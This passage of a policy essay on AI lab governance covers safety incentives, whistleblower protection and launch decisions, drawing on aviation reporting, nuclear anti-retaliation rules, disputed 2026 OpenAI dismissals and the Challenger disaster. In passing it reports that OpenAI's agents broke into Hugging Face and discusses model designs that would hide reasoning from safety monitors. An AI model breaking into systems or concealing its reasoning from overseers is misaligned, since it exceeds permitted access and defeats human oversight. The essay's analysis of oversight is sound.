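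An American AI lab that listed its shares would have to publish how it pays its top executives, so outsiders could examine its bonuses as closely as Boeing's. But the lab would also face investors' expectations every quarter. Earlier research cited by Chircop and colleagues found higher injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that some of them reach their targets by neglecting safety.

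Microsoft set the nearest precedent in the technology industry. In May 2024, after hackers had broken into its systems, it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also addresses incentives for excessive risk-taking. An AI lab could base part of its bonuses on whether teams finished their safety tests before a launch and how quickly they fixed the problems they found. Someone outside the lab would have to choose the tests, since managers could pick easy ones. People with the authority to stop a launch should earn the same whether or not it goes ahead, which probably means paying them in cash instead of shares.

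A director or auditor reviewing such a scheme can repeat the Boeing calculation by setting the safety score to zero and seeing how much of the bonus is left.

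## Making it safe to report and disagree

Even a board that chooses and pays its leaders well may not hear about a danger if the people who know about it keep quiet. Suppose 20 engineers know of a fault, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88 per cent. If the company dismisses a colleague who spoke up, and the 20 engineers each become half as likely to report, that chance drops to 64 per cent. If the work is secret and only three engineers know of the fault, the same change in willingness to report lowers the chance from 27 to 14 per cent.

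American aviation and nuclear power have worked for decades to make it safe to speak up. Pilots can report their own mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. The nuclear regulator can punish a company that retaliates against staff who raise concerns.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

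The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no authority over them, took over the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, who include retired pilots and controllers, read the report and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. Then they date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without saying who reported it.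 NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports as evidence against the people who sent them. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from radar. It can then put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives any fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

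- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can therefore keep flying, with the stamped strip as proof of having reported in time. The scheme does not protect a pilot who flies low over a beach to impress friends. Pilots who make mistakes have a selfish reason to report them, so the scheme does not depend on unusual honesty.

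NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver of penalties binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot who reports. Many airlines have therefore set up separate programmes in which a company manager, an FAA inspector and usually a union representative review each report and agree on what to do. NASA cannot make anyone fix a hazard, and its analysts do not check most reports independently. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens.

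### Where just culture draws the line

Under European Union aviation law, a just culture does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In a 2001 guide for hospitals, David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used way of deciding which conduct to protect.

| What a mechanic did | Marx's category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot to refit a cap after an interruption | Human error | Support the mechanic and make the step harder to forget |
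| Skipped a check that the whole shift skips, thinking it unnecessary | At-risk behaviour | Coach the mechanic and find out why everyone skips it |
| Signed for a check while knowing that the part was cracked | Reckless behaviour | Discipline |

The middle row is the hardest to judge, because the mechanic broke a rule on purpose but did not see the danger. Often this is normalisation of deviance, and punishing one person would leave the habit in place. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. If so, blaming the individual will do little to prevent a repeat.

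Safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that no definition settles such cases, because people must still interpret words like "negligence". He thinks who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. If the manager who set a mechanic's impossible schedule also decides whether the mechanic was reckless, staff have good reason to hide their mistakes.

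Fear of punishment can stop staff from reporting many of their mistakes. In 2001 Denmark passed a law giving aviation staff confidentiality and protection from penalties if they reported their mistakes. Its air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the national air traffic control company. Flying had presumably not become that much more dangerous, so controllers must have left many mistakes unreported before the law. The figures don't measure whether the extra reports made flying safer.

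### The nuclear ban on retaliation

Confidentiality helps less when only a few people could have known about a problem, because their managers can guess who reported it. US nuclear law therefore also protects people who raise concerns openly. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear operators and their contractors from dismissing or otherwise penalising employees for protected activities. These include telling the employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a possible violation, refusing to do something unlawful, and testifying. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence. A separate rule on deliberate misconduct lets the NRC act against individual managers.

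The regulation also bars agreements that would stop or discourage an employee from taking a safety concern to the NRC. But an employee who raises a concern can still be disciplined for other reasons. A dismissed employee who wants the job back must complain to the US Department of Labor within 180 days and show that the protected activity contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

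Banning retaliation is not enough if staff expect it anyway or believe that nobody will listen. In 1996 the NRC issued a non-binding policy statement saying that it expects a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employers encourage staff to raise concerns, review them promptly according to their importance, and tell the person who raised them what happened. The policy followed trouble at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where engineers had suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns. Before Millstone's owner could restart the reactors, the NRC required it to hire independent overseers to monitor how it handled employees' concerns.

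NRC inspectors look for signs of a chilling effect. Some work permanently at each plant and hear what staff say. Visiting teams regularly interview employees and ask whether they would hesitate to raise a safety concern, and why. The agency also tracks how many complaints it receives directly from staff, since a burst from one department may mean that people there have given up on their managers. If it finds a problem, it can send the company a public letter asking how the company will respond. It doesn't have to prove retaliation first, because people can be afraid even if their fear is mistaken.

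The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, received such a letter in March 2016 about its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The previous November, operators restarting a reactor there had doubts about taking a cooling system out of service, but went ahead under pressure from outside the control room. The water level in another part of the plant then rose higher than they intended, and they had to bring the system back. NRC staff later concluded from interviews that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. TVA had to set out its remedies in writing and discuss them at a public meeting.

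In November 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of $903,471 over the restart, partly because TVA staff had given it incomplete or inaccurate information. The letter had come four months after the restart, soon enough to help people who were still working in that control room, but the proposed fine took five years, which was too late to help them.

Investigations under aviation's law against retaliation can be slow. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager whose retaliation complaint took the government nearly four years to investigate. He died by suicide three years later, while still giving evidence. Ten more Boeing employees went public after another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died. Wilson and colleagues point out that Boeing's critics had not known about one another, so the company could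 dismiss each complaint separately. A central collection of reports, like NASA's, makes it easier to see that several people have noticed the same fault.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

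Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, with his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Even if OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, the clause could have kept people quiet, because few would risk most of their savings on the chance that the company would not enforce it.

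In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had banned criticism, and it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They explained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

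- to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punishing such criticism financially
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The last of these goes further than the nuclear rules, which mainly protect employees who talk to their employer or the government. It would also leave the employee to judge whether the other channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that an impatient employee would decide too soon that they had.

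A month later, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers. A nuclear operator that required such consent before staff took a safety concern to the NRC would be breaking 10 CFR 50.7, but OpenAI's employees had to rely on a rule written to protect investors.

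In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can read a published policy to see what a company promises, but they can't tell from it whether staff believe those promises.

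Sayidali and colleagues describe why employees might not speak up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell who is right.

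### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in early October 2026: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerns the designs of its models, which are the company's most closely guarded secrets. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on why developers should keep this reasoning readable. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

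The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer Balesni helped write a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such designs. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Both men were in touch with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had drafted a similar proposal and whom METR had hired to help with its inquiry.

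On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

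#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced in full, OpenAI's research leaders described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. They insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

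OpenAI later told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as alleging a "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

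#### The researchers' account

The three deny ever having shared confidential information outside the company or having been The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to it. Each of them describes being given a different reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had used both OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, and he called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.
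- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets. He had shared the proposal with Greenblatt, but said that he had removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it.
- Wang said that OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody what was in it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

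In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, the three wrote that they had coordinated their dealings with outsiders with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In a post quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. He later wrote that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people, according to The Hans India.

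#### What both sides accept

Nobody disputes that all three had openly raised safety concerns, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that he and Balesni had contact with Greenblatt. Both sides also agree with the letter's recommendations that OpenAI bring in outside safety assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside researchers.

They disagree about whether the three mishandled information and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI has published no evidence on either point. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was a pretext, since evidence about a leak may itself be secret and former employees have a right to privacy. But neither concern prevents OpenAI from telling the three exactly what it believes they did wrong. They say they never received a written explanation, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write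 to them.

### Would other staff now hesitate?

An NRC inspector could investigate a chilling effect at OpenAI without first deciding who is right about the dismissals. The inspector would interview the colleagues who remain and ask whether they would hesitate to raise a concern or speak frankly to an outside assessor.

The public evidence suggests that some OpenAI employees would hesitate to raise safety concerns. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise them or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the matter, but the undisputed facts would also make a cautious employee hesitate. Three people whose work involved outside safety groups or open criticism lost their jobs on the same day, and their colleagues don't know exactly what they did. An employee who can't tell which conversation was unacceptable will probably avoid all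 conversations of that kind. The phone checks may also make staff wary of private messages that OpenAI wouldn't object to.

Some evidence points the other way. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also went ahead with a trial in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the dismissals, noted that OpenAI employees used to criticise the company publicly without losing their jobs. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

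Mowshowitz also observed that OpenAI would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant them. Staff will learn more from actions that require the company to give something up. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". It could do this without revealing anything about the case. It could also let an independent reviewer read the investigation file and tell staff whether the evidence supports the dismissals.

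The most serious risk is to the assessors' work. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, OpenAI could give the assessors desks, passwords and documents, and they still might not learn what its staff know.

### What the law protects in late 2026

No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI employees who report a danger. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

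| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the act | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, state attorney general, federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |
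| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer and authorities, or the public in limited cases | In force; AI Act breaches explicitly covered since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Employer, Congress, federal authorities | Proposed |

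#### California

SB 53 bars developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from retaliating against covered employees or using contracts to silence them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and tell their directors about such reports every quarter. If a report accuses a director or senior officer of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that person. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company then faces the same high burden of proof as a nuclear operator.

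The law leaves out many people and many dangers. An engineer who discovers a problem but has no safety duties isn't a covered employee, and neither is a contractor. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who reasonably fears an accident that could kill 20 people would therefore have to rely on other laws.

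The OpenAI dismissals show another gap in SB 53's protections. The law might well protect an employee who warns a manager that a new design could let a model escape human control, but not one who gives the same warning to METR, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a disclosure.

#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53 and, unlike it, can protect people who go public. It protects them if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public faces an obvious and imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose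 models, opened its own channel for anonymous reports.

A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is breaking the law, not just that a model is dangerous. This matters less than it would in the United States because ignoring such a danger can itself be illegal under the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. A bigger problem is that most leading labs employ most of their staff in the United States, where an engineer dismissed by an American company could have difficulty enforcing European rights.

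#### The proposed American law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law, a protection the "Right to Warn" signers had found missing. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. It offers no rewards, unlike the SEC's programme for reporting securities fraud.

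By November 2026 the bill had not become law. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but their plans for AI are still unclear.

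Federal law could also weaken existing protections. A House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without adopting protections like Grassley's, AI employees could have fewer rights than they do now.

### When the danger is itself a secret

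AI labs have good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a leaked design, and a hostile government could use it without any of the lab's precautions.

Wilson and colleagues think the conflict between secrecy and whistleblowing is often exaggerated. A whistleblower can usually report the result of a safety test without explaining how the model works. When a report does need those details, American law already lets people give trade secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Giving the same secrets to a competitor or a newspaper would still be illegal.

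This works well for a failed safety test, but less well for the concern at the centre of the OpenAI dispute. If a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable, an employee could hardly explain the danger without describing the design, which is itself secret. Since building it is probably legal, the trade-secret exception might not apply.

Anthropic has a clearer rule for dealing with METR. According to Hindustan Times, its staff should share information with METR's embedded researchers except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees no longer have to guess what they may discuss, but they also can't tell METR about a dangerous architecture. A lab could close that gap by letting any employee describe anything to one or two named outsiders bound by strict confidentiality. Those outsiders would need enough expertise to understand the design and a way to reach the board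 without going through management. They would also add a risk of leaks, which is a reason to appoint very few.

### How reporting channels fail

Some reporting channels fail because nobody uses them. In an anonymous survey described by Wilson and colleagues, some AI employees did not know how to report a concern to the government, or thought that doing so would break their confidentiality agreements. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A law against dismissal does little for an employee who fears being given duller projects or invited to fewer meetings. Only a handful of answers were published, so they can't show how common such fears are. A lab that receives no reports can also use surveys to check whether employees are keeping concerns to themselves.

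Other channels receive warnings that lead to nothing. OpenAI staff warned executives that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough, but the executives put the release schedule first, according to a New York Times report cited in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Managers have to reject some warnings, because not all of them are right, but they can still record who decided, on what evidence, and what would change their minds, and share this with the person who raised the concern. An employee who gets no answer can't tell whether the company investigated the danger or forgot about it, and probably won't report the next one.

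A reporting channel can also lead back to the person the complaint is about. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the company commissioned an investigation into what had happened. Employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Anyone who wanted to criticise Altman had to consider that he, once again their chief executive, might find out.

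Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in the October 2024 version of its safety policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive responsible for the policy, and reports about that executive could go to the board. SB 53 similarly keeps a report from any director or officer accused in it. Neither rule helps much if the whole leadership supports the decision that worries the employee, as executives often will when the complaint is about a launch date. The employee then needs someone outside the company who can demand an answer, as the NRC did at Watts Bar.

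## Deciding whether to launch

Staff who feel safe to speak still need leaders who act on what they hear. On 27 January 1986, engineers who had worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets told NASA that it would be too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. Their own managers overruled them that night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

### Four years of damaged seals

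Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

In a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. The shuttle was already flying by December 1982, when Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, so a single failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983.

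| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | They left it out of the next flight's top-level review |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | They accepted further damage, because they expected at most 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far at 53°F (12°C) | Gas had got past rings in both boosters | They noted that cold made this more likely, but judged it acceptable |
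| April 1985 | One ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had reached its backup | They imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

A launch constraint is a problem that someone has to resolve or explain before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed this constraint and also waived it. His superiors in the shuttle programme did not know it existed.

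One precaution even made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians checked that the rings sealed by pumping air between them, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure to make the check more reliable, more than half of the flights had such damage. Engineers at both organisations knew of the connection.

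Thiokol also tested how cold affected the rubber. At 100°F (38°C) a ring stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had still not recovered after ten minutes, but in a booster it had to seal within a fraction of a second. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a failed joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, and that October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" The members were struggling to get help from other departments.

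In December Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the problem, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused the request, but Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch.

### The conference call

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They prepared charts and began a conference call with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center at 8:45 pm Florida time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from testimony.

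Lund recommended that NASA wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that it might force NASA to wait until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do so.

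Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the photographs and sketches again until they realised they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote.

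At about 11 pm Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions the rocket was qualified for.

Half an hour later, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other top officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

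### Who had to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready. That night, Boisjoly testified, the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund remembered the same reversal but said he had recognised it only several days later.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and they were at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger launched. Missing data count in favour of launching if engineers have to prove that a launch is dangerous, but are a reason to wait if managers have to prove that it is safe. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or later the next day.

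The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. During the call, people compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission found a strong link when it included the flights without damage.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage in these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

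The four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, so the managers heard a weaker case than the data supported. That partly excuses them for doubting the engineers' argument, but not for treating their doubts as sufficient grounds to launch.

### Did the managers gamble?

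In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the organisation's idea of acceptable risk had changed over several years. She called this change the normalisation of deviance. When she began her research, she suspected that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

Engineers come to accept damage in small steps. They find something that the design does not allow, such as a burnt O-ring, analyse it and decide that the remaining margin is enough. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their analysis. When they find slightly worse damage, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step looks reasonable to people who have taken the earlier ones, though it might horrify a newcomer.

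The rival explanation is that managers act as "amoral calculators", who break a safety rule when they calculate that they will gain more than they lose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations find this explanation more comfortable because it blames bad people.

Much of the record supports Vaughan. Thiokol and NASA discussed the erosion in formal reviews, and Thiokol's engineers supplied the arguments for continuing to fly. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, so Mulloy broke no rule by granting them. Hardy also refused to launch against Thiokol's advice, which someone gambling with the crew's lives would be unlikely to do.

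Other evidence suggests that managers knew about the danger but did not want to hear about it. Lund had received Boisjoly's written warning six months earlier. An 18-page analysis mentioned the effect of cold, but by the time it reached NASA's top-level review it had been cut to one page that left this out. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman likened the decisions to Russian roulette. But he also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", which is closer to Vaughan's view.

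Normalisation explains the years before the launch better than the final decision. By then everyone on the call knew the temperature was outside past experience, so habit alone could not make it look normal. Pressure from an important customer probably led the managers to agree to the launch, even if none of them expected anyone to die. A board should therefore look for both causes, because punishing reckless managers won't correct a standard that has slipped, and training staff to notice slipping standards won't help if a contractor is afraid to annoy its customer.

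### What 24 successful flights prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 earlier flights was weaker than it sounds. If every flight has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 per cent. The record therefore could not rule out losing one shuttle in every nine flights.

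| Safe flights in a row | 95% upper bound on the risk per flight |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 87 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, whereas working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights could hardly settle the disagreement, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, a run of 24 flights would be safe 79 per cent of the time. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before those flights should have raised the probability of the managers' figure only to 56 per cent.

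The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but Challenger's rings were more than 20°F colder than on any earlier flight. Damage on earlier flights was much better evidence of the risk than the absence of a disaster. Managers were reassured that the worst erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had gone only a third as deep as a cut that made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

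He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Risk per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than NASA's, so engineers can be overconfident too. Feynman found that standards had slipped for the engines too. The aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

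*Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer, points out that the shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights would have been about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39 per cent on the engineers' estimate.

### Columbia and Davis-Besse

NASA redesigned the boosters' joints after Challenger and completed 87 more flights without losing a shuttle. Then, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

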